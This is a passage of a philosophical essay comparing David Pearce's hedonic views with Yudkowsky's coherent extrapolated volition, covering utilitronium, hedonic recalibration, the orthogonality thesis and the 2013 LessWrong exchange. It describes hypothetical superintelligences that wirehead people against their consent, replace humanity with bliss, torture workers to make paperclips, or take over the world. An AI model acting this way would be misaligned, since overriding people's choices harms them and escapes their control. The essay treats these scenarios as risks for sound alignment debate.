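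Psychological hedonism is a big assumption, and CEV also has some protection against this outcome. Many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, and Yudkowsky would count that wish. CEV also sets a higher bar for bringing something about than for preventing it, and a wish for utilitronium would have to clear that bar. It would also count for less because it is far from what people want now.

One LessWrong reader asked why CEV wouldn't lead to bliss if bliss really is the best use of the universe, and another expected that it would. This is awkward for Pearce. If informed people would choose bliss, CEV can deliver it with their approval, and if they would refuse it, his proposed superintelligence would have to overrule them.

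Pearce replies that people can't wish for what they can't imagine. The extrapolated volition of Neanderthals, or of a tribe born blind, might leave out most of what makes later lives good, and he fears that CEV would "lock in mediocrity" in the same way. He says that if we ever experienced superhuman happiness, we would never want to lose it, and he asks whether that counts as extrapolated volition.

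Knowing what an experience is like may require having it, so to get a fully informed verdict on bliss, a machine might have to make its model of each person experience bliss. But someone who has just taken heroin may be a worse judge of it, despite knowing more about it. Under CEV, whether a judgement formed in that way counts would depend on whether people, as they are now, want it to. Many would not, and Pearce could fairly call that a bias towards the minds we happen to have.

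### What good feelings leave out

Yudkowsky's main objection to a happiness goal is the complexity of value, the idea that what humans care about doesn't reduce to one simple quantity. His list includes love, fairness, self-reliance, moral argument and "juvenile mischief". In his 2025 postings, Pearce explains this variety differently. He says evolution attached pleasure and pain to our thoughts and relationships, which may give us the illusion that we have risen above pleasure and pain. He could be right about where our values came from, but it wouldn't follow that we should be content with the pleasure if someone took the relationships away.

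The philosopher Robert Nozick tested that thought in 1974 by imagining an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not merely feel as though we were doing them. If he is right, people care about more than how their lives feel.

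A hedonist can answer that people cling to what they know. Someone who found out that they had been in the machine all along might not want to leave. This makes the refusal to plug in weaker evidence that pleasure isn't the only good. It matters less for choosing a superintelligence's goal, because a superintelligence that plugged in someone who prefers the real world would be acting against that preference, whatever caused it.

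A welfare goal could override consent in this way. Prinzing's example is a machine that maximises human happiness by putting electrodes in our brains and leaving us in "vacuous, drooling euphoria". A theory of welfare that counted more than happiness would avoid this. Prinzing includes autonomy in well-being and proposes telling the AI to love everyone equally, which he thinks would make it reluctant to impose a foreign idea of the good life on anyone. Pearce can't easily give that answer, because he measures welfare by how beings feel.

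The philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects the problem to ordinary tolerance. A strict utilitarian has to regret that the matter in a neighbour's stamp collection isn't being used to produce more bliss, whereas a liberal thinks the collection is none of our business. Carlsmith holds that being nice to others includes giving their preferences some intrinsic weight, even when we don't share them. He doesn't think preferences should decide everything, since some people are sadists, and he accepts that we may cross a boundary to stop someone from torturing a child at home. If pigs count morally, the same reasoning would let a superintelligence close a factory farm, but not turn the farmer into something happier.

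CEV can also override people, because it follows their volitions rather than their decisions. Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because we are bad at extrapolating each other and too eager to run each other's lives. He would allow a superintelligence more latitude. People who object to what CEV does may be told that their wiser selves approve, with no easy way to check.

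### Replacing everyone with utilitronium

Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, accepts that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, seem committed to converting all the matter they can reach, including humans and other animals, into utilitronium. They can't put this off to the distant future, because they hold that pleasure counts equally whenever it occurs. In the "shockwave", self-copying probes would spread utilitronium through the galaxies at close to the speed of light.

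In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce calls this outcome intuitively "archetypically non-friendly" because it would eliminate every existing form of life, but he isn't sure the intuition is right. People object that the bliss wouldn't be *theirs*, but he doubts that anyone has a lasting self to lose. He also points out that nobody complains of losing their sense of identity during an orgasm. However, people usually choose that experience, and their sense of identity returns afterwards.

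Pearce suggests a compromise, which he calls "theoretically inelegant", in which utilitronium fills the universe outside an inhabited region. Few people today would mind if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. The compromise might satisfy the inhabitants, but a machine that maximised pleasure would have no reason to stop at their border.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so his ethics doesn't rest on maximising pleasure. He told Joy that what ultimately matters is abolishing experience below hedonic zero. Once a civilisation had done that, it would have no duty to turn itself into anything. Negative utilitarianism has its own notorious problem, since destroying the world would also end suffering. Pearce says he isn't trying to destroy the world, and he worries that talking about his view drives away people who might otherwise help to abolish suffering.

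### Hedonic recalibration

Pearce prefers hedonic recalibration, which he presents as an alternative or complement to CEV. Each being would keep its ups and downs, but biotechnology would raise the whole range until even the worst moments were better than the best we know. A recalibrated person would still notice that one plan was going worse than another. Constant maximum pleasure would remove that information, and Pearce thinks such a state is incompatible with intelligence. He wants scientists to study people such as Jo Cameron, whose baseline mood is unusually high, to see what could go wrong.

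In the letter, Pearce imagines a community of fanatical mathematicians who say they care only about theorems, not happiness. Recalibration would make their lives feel far more worth living than before, and they could keep their theorems without adopting anyone else's idea of paradise. He therefore claims that the proposal is neutral between utilitarianism, ethics based on duties or virtues, and views that recognise several kinds of good, as well as between religious and secular beliefs.

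The claim is plausible for adults who choose the treatment. Most moral traditions don't forbid waking up in a better mood, and a mathematician who dislikes the result could presumably go back. It is much less plausible as an instruction to a superintelligence that will recalibrate everyone:

- Someone who believes in a duty to respect consent will object if the machine treats people who refuse.
- Someone who thinks that a good person grieves painfully for a dead child won't want to make such grief impossible.
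- A classical utilitarian will accept recalibration only as a stage on the way to more pleasure.

Pearce's evidence about depression also counts against him here. If treatment gives depressed people new values, a much larger change in mood will probably change what the mathematicians value, even if nobody chooses the new values for them. He partly admits this. After telling Joy that a higher baseline needn't alter anyone's values or relationships, he added that this was "the homely story I tell a conservative audience", and that in practice life would change beyond our imagination. Later in the interview he said that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", a position on which few ethical systems are neutral.

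Recalibration works better as a complement to CEV than as a replacement. It doesn't determine who should govern, what to build or how to settle a dispute, so a superintelligence would need another goal to decide those questions. People could also approve recalibration through CEV, which would resolve the worry about consent, at least for humans. Pearce concedes that neither scheme is socially realistic if superintelligence arrives soon.

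### An invented example: ten humans and thirty pigs

Suppose a world contains 10 humans and 30 farmed pigs, and a superintelligence can bring about one of three futures. In A, farming continues. In B, it ends farming and recalibrates everyone's mood, but the humans miss cheap meat and end up slightly less happy than in A. In C, it replaces everyone with bliss worth 1,000 points. The figures are invented. Zero stands for hedonic zero, and one point is worth the same in a pig as in a human.

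| | A: keep farming | B: end farming, recalibrate | C: replace everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each human | +6 | +5 | none left |
| Each pig | −4 | +3 | none left |
| Human welfare | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Total welfare | −60 | 140 | 1,000 |
| Total suffering | 120 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that maximised total welfare would choose C. If C weren't available, it would choose B, even if a pig's feelings counted only a twentieth as much as a human's. A machine that maximised human welfare alone would choose A. It would reject C only because no humans would be left to enjoy it, so it might still use Prinzing's electrodes.

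Recalibration makes another future possible, in which the farms stay open and the machine alters the pigs to enjoy them. If the pigs reached +3, total welfare would be 60 + 90 = 150, which is more than in B. Pearce wants the slaughterhouses closed, but on these figures a machine that maximized total welfare wouldn't close them.

A machine that only minimised suffering would rank B and C equally. Pearce told Joy that he is a "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that happiness decides between outcomes with equal suffering. C is better under that rule, although he says his view doesn't oblige a superintelligence to replace a happy civilisation with utilitronium.

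Counting wishes gives different answers. Suppose six humans prefer A to B, four prefer B to A, and all ten rank C last. A would win a vote by 6 to 4, and the farms would stay. If three of A's supporters changed their minds on reflection, B would win by 7 to 3. If the pigs' wishes also counted, as under Sentientist CEV, and all 30 pigs preferred B, then B would win by 34 to 6 before the humans reflected and by 37 to 3 afterwards.

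A 7 to 3 majority doesn't settle what CEV would do, because three people with firm objections might outweigh seven with faint preferences. If the AI found no agreement and left the matter alone, farming would go on. The AI might also stop the farms without changing anyone's mood, which would take less agreement. The outcome for C is much clearer because the humans unanimously reject it. If that rejection survived reflection, CEV would rule out C however much bliss it contained, while a machine choosing among A, B and C by total welfare would pick C if it were worth more than 140.

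## Judging whether a superintelligence would become benevolent by itself

In the example of the humans and pigs, each machine pursued the goal its makers gave it. Pearce thinks one kind of superintelligence wouldn't need to be given a benevolent goal, because it would understand suffering well enough to want to end it. Yudkowsky grew up reading Pearce and once believed something similar, but he gave up that belief in 2003. Pearce applies his argument only to minds that can feel, so even if it is correct, it gives no reason to expect benevolence from digital machines that he thinks feel nothing.

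### From feeling pain to preventing it

In his 2012 essay, Pearce gives six provisional criteria for a full-spectrum superintelligence, which understands feelings as well as formal facts. It must bind its perceptions into a unified picture of the world, have a self, take other beings' perspectives, tell what is important from what is trivial, and reason within unfamiliar states of consciousness, such as a bat's experience of echolocation. It must also have the ability that IQ tests measure, which he considers necessary for science but only a small part of intelligence.

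His argument that this mind would be benevolent has five steps:

1. How agony feels to the person in it is an objective fact about the world.
2. A superintelligence can't be ignorant of so basic a kind of fact.
3. To represent someone's agony fully, a mind has to feel it, and a mind that feels agony wants it to stop.
4. An unbiased mind gives no special weight to its own point of view, so it wants to stop everyone's agony.
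5. A full-spectrum superintelligence is therefore benevolent towards all sentient beings.

In support of step 2, Pearce argued in 2020 that calling a machine generally intelligent when it can't grasp pleasure and pain is like calling someone intelligent who could never grasp basic arithmetic. Step 4 rests on his view that evolution gave each of us the illusion of being at the centre of the world, a mistake he thinks a better mind would correct.

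His model for step 3 is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel the touch or pain they see in others. Pearce writes that if you cut yourself, someone with the condition may feel a stab of pain as acute as yours. He thinks this makes deliberate cruelty practically impossible, and imagines a superintelligence with a far more general version of the same ability.

Mirror-touch synaesthesia gives Pearce's argument limited support. Someone who feels your pain could stop feeling it by helping you, but they could also look away or leave the room, and a superintelligence that could edit its own mind could remove its ability to feel your pain. Empathy can also favour some people over others. Pearce warns that raising people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, might make them less friendly to outsiders by tying them more closely to their own group. Mirror-touch synaesthesia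 therefore can't replace step 4, which needs its own defence.

Pearce's argument may not apply to machines, either. In a 2019 comment on a reprint of his *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, G Gordon Worley III objected that humans understand other people using the same mental processes they use to understand themselves. If a superintelligence modelled people in some other way, there would be no reason to expect it to feel what they feel.

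Even if all five steps hold, the result might alarm many people. Pearce allows that a full-spectrum superintelligence might turn your matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel", though it couldn't wantonly hurt you. He also finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to continue in their present form.

### The orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximiser

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with formalising it. The paper calls for a positive argument from people who assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality, and Pearce has one.

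The standard illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. Yudkowsky explained to Pearce how such a machine would work. It has an accurate model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it always takes the action that it expects to produce the most paperclips. If N(s) is the number of paperclips in outcome s, and P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the machine takes action a, then it chooses the action with the highest value of

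Σ P(s | a) × N(s),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It uses the same rule to decide whether to modify itself. Nothing in this design requires pleasure or pain.

In an invented example, the machine can pay a town's workers, which yields 1,000 paperclips, or torture them into working faster. Torture yields 1,200 paperclips if they submit and 600 if they revolt. If the machine puts the chance of a revolt at 10%, it expects 0.9 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 600 = 1,140 paperclips from torture, so it tortures them. If it then studies human pain more closely and raises its estimate to 50%, it expects only 900 from torture, so it pays them. Learning about pain changed the machine's behaviour by changing the probabilities, while N still counts only paperclips.

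Yudkowsky told Pearce in 2013 that moral beliefs can be true, and that a universe of happiness is better than a universe of paperclips. Pearce's 2020 essay nonetheless traces the paperclip scenario to MIRI's supposed view that value judgements can't be true or false. Yudkowsky thinks the machine could know that it was making people miserable and still have no reason to stop. Moral realists who expect a superintelligence to discover moral facts as it discovers mathematical ones therefore still have to explain why it would act on them.

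### The 2013 exchange

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about whether a superintelligence would become benevolent by itself in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong guide co-written by the user crazy88. According to the guide, an ideally rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility represents the agent's own preferences. In one example, Jane is deciding between hamburger and monkfish at a restaurant.

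Pearce argued that Jane would enjoy a hamburger only slightly more than a veggie burger, while having its throat slit is a terrible experience for the cow. He thought it irrational to favour the weaker preference merely because it is one's own, and compared this to building "geocentric bias into physics". A commenter called GloriaSidorum replied that if Jane's aim is her own pleasure, the hamburger serves it well. This reply is fair, because Jane can know exactly how strong the cow's preference is without sharing it, and Pearce hasn't shown that she makes a factual mistake by acting on her own preference.

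Pearce also tried to show that an intelligent paperclipper would lose interest in paperclips. He imagined a man conditioned, perhaps with electrodes in his brain's reward centres, to love paperclips above everything. If this man studied his own brain, he would learn that paperclips seemed valuable to him only because of signals from his pleasure and pain centres. Drugs that blocked those signals would end the obsession. Pearce contrasted this with agony, which he considered bad in itself.

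Yudkowsky answered that he had a different kind of machine in mind. A paperclip maximiser isn't motivated by pleasure, so it couldn't discover that it is. Pearce's story is doubtful even for humans. He holds that our love for our friends depends on the same brain circuits, but people don't generally stop loving their friends when they learn neuroscience.

Pearce then asked how a machine could discover what pain and pleasure feel like without changing its goal. He wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

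Yudkowsky replied that the machine could predict everything Pearce would ever do or say about happiness, and could explain why he wrote papers on how hard it is to describe. Yudkowsky sees knowledge as narrowing down the possible states of the universe, and by that standard the machine would have nothing left to learn about Pearce's happiness. He added that if understanding a mind required being moved by what moves it, Pearce couldn't understand a sentient paperclip maximiser without wanting to make paperclips himself.

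He also had an explanation for the appeal of Pearce's view. He thinks that when happiness seems desirable to us, we are experiencing our brain's instruction to pursue it, but we can't recognise it as an instruction by looking inward. So when we imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, we imagine it following the instruction too.

Another commenter, shminux, offered psychopaths as a counterexample, since they can understand what people feel and use it against them. Pearce replied that psychopaths do misunderstand the world, because they are even more subject than other people to the illusion that it centres on them. Shminux accused him of shifting the goalposts. Ordinary people seem to me a better test than psychopaths, who may never have felt another person's pain. Most adults know what a bad toothache is like, and most can hear that a stranger has one and do nothing.

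The commenter whowhowho defended a position close to Pearce's with a different argument. Whowhowho argued that a paperclip maximiser wants to become more capable but can't tell in advance which knowledge will help. It may therefore have to investigate feelings, and doing so might change its goal before it could prevent the change. Others replied that it could refuse to investigate anything that risky, just as Gandhi would presumably refuse to read a book that might make him evil. It could also work out how to keep its goal fixed before exploring further. Whowhowho answered that a machine this cautious would be giving up possible improvements.

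This shows that a goal might drift, but not that it would drift towards kindness. A machine whose values changed whenever it encountered a new kind of experience might end up caring about almost anything.

### What "understanding" has to include

ArisKatsaris, another participant, thought the two sides disagreed only about the word "understanding". This is largely right and exposes a weakness in Pearce's argument. If understanding agony means being able to predict and explain it, a superintelligence would surely understand it but might not care. If understanding agony includes being moved to stop it, anything that understands agony cares by definition, but Pearce needs another reason to think that every superintelligence would understand it. His criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence make this harder to see because they require the mind to know what matters, which he admits is "hugely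 contentious".

One commenter broke the dispute into two questions, both of which are open:

- Can a mind feel anguish without wanting it to stop?
- Does a mind have to feel anguish to know all the facts about it?

Pearce's argument works only if the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. His distinction between liking and wanting makes the first answer less certain. Another comment in the exchange gave heroin as an example of bliss without desire. Yudkowsky replied that heroin users want more of it later, so the bliss still affects their motivation. But if bliss can occur without any desire at the time, Pearce's argument needs an explanation of why agony couldn't occur without any desire to end it.

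A mind could also contain agony that had no influence on its decisions. A commenter called Kawoomba argued that if the machine modelled a suffering person closely enough, the model would be a part of the machine that felt pain. Others replied that a simpler model might make the same predictions without suffering, and that a suffering part would make no difference unless it controlled what the machine did. If Kawoomba is right, a machine could create suffering inside itself by studying people and still keep making paperclips.

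Yudkowsky's account also has a gap, and Pearce is entitled to say that prediction leaves something out. If a woman born unable to feel pain became the world's best pain specialist and could predict exactly what any patient would say and do, it's natural to think that she would still learn something when she first felt pain. Yudkowsky would deny that she had been missing any fact about her patients, but his denial depends on a definition of knowledge that many philosophers would reject.

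However, the paperclip scenario doesn't depend on Yudkowsky winning that argument. It only requires a machine that pursues its goal effectively, and a machine can do that without knowing what pain is like, just as the specialist can run a hospital or a torture chamber without knowing it.

### A digital machine would still need a goal

Pearce agrees with much of this in the case of digital computers. He thinks they have no experience, so he says that a digital machine "can't know or care" about the beings it affects. Someone might program it to fill the universe with utilitronium or with "dolorium", matter arranged for maximum suffering, and it would have no insight into the difference. In another comment on LessWrong, he accepted that the orthogonality thesis was plausible for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence if the usual picture of software rapidly improving itself was right,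 though he wasn't convinced that it was.

In a 2019 reply to Worley's comment, Algekalipso defended Pearce but also conceded that an insentient AI could "take over the world", in the sense of deciding what the future looks like, even though it could never explore the varieties of experience. Algekalipso added that the argument gives us no reason to stop worrying about such an AI.

Pearce's argument therefore doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem of choosing a goal for this kind of machine. If someone builds such a machine without a good goal, its intelligence won't give it one. The biological route that Pearce prefers could take centuries, and a powerful digital machine could arrive much sooner.

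### Pearce's doubts about digital AI

Pearce also worried less about such a machine because he doubted digital AI would become capable enough to replace us. In 2012 he accepted that faster computers would improve at mathematics and other rule-following tasks, but he was sceptical about most other abilities. He thought navigating a hostile environment would leave the fastest conventional supercomputer "grinding away until Doomsday". He expected a rogue AI that couldn't read minds to be vulnerable to human cunning. He also dismissed the idea of an AI intelligence explosion as a human projection, because he thought a digital computer has no self to understand and no mind to improve.

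Pearce didn't regard these arguments as decisive. He thought it safest to be agnostic about whether robots would ever match humans at modelling the world or other minds in most open-ended settings.

AI systems in 2026 have proved famous mathematical conjectures, which is the kind of progress Pearce allowed for. But they can also discuss people's beliefs and motives at length, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do a growing share of the research that produces better AI. These abilities count heavily against his doubts about self-improvement and somewhat against his doubts about mind-reading. A program can evidently help build a better one without whatever kind of self Pearce had in mind. Success with software is weaker evidence about robots in unfamiliar surroundings, where he thought even a bumblebee outperformed the machines of his day.

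We can't tell from any of this whether AI systems feel anything. A language model learns to describe pain from the writing of people who have felt it, so even an excellent description is weak evidence that the model feels pain. Pearce could be right that digital machines are not sentient, however capable they become.

The abilities of today's AI systems make it harder for Pearce to hold that a mind needs experience to understand people well. If these systems have no experience, then a machine can predict and work with people without feeling anything, much as Yudkowsky said. If they do have experience, Pearce is wrong that digital computers can't have it. He can still say that no digital machine will find out what a bat's echolocation feels like. But a machine wouldn't need to know that to run every pig farm on Earth, and how it treated the pigs would depend on the goal it had been given.
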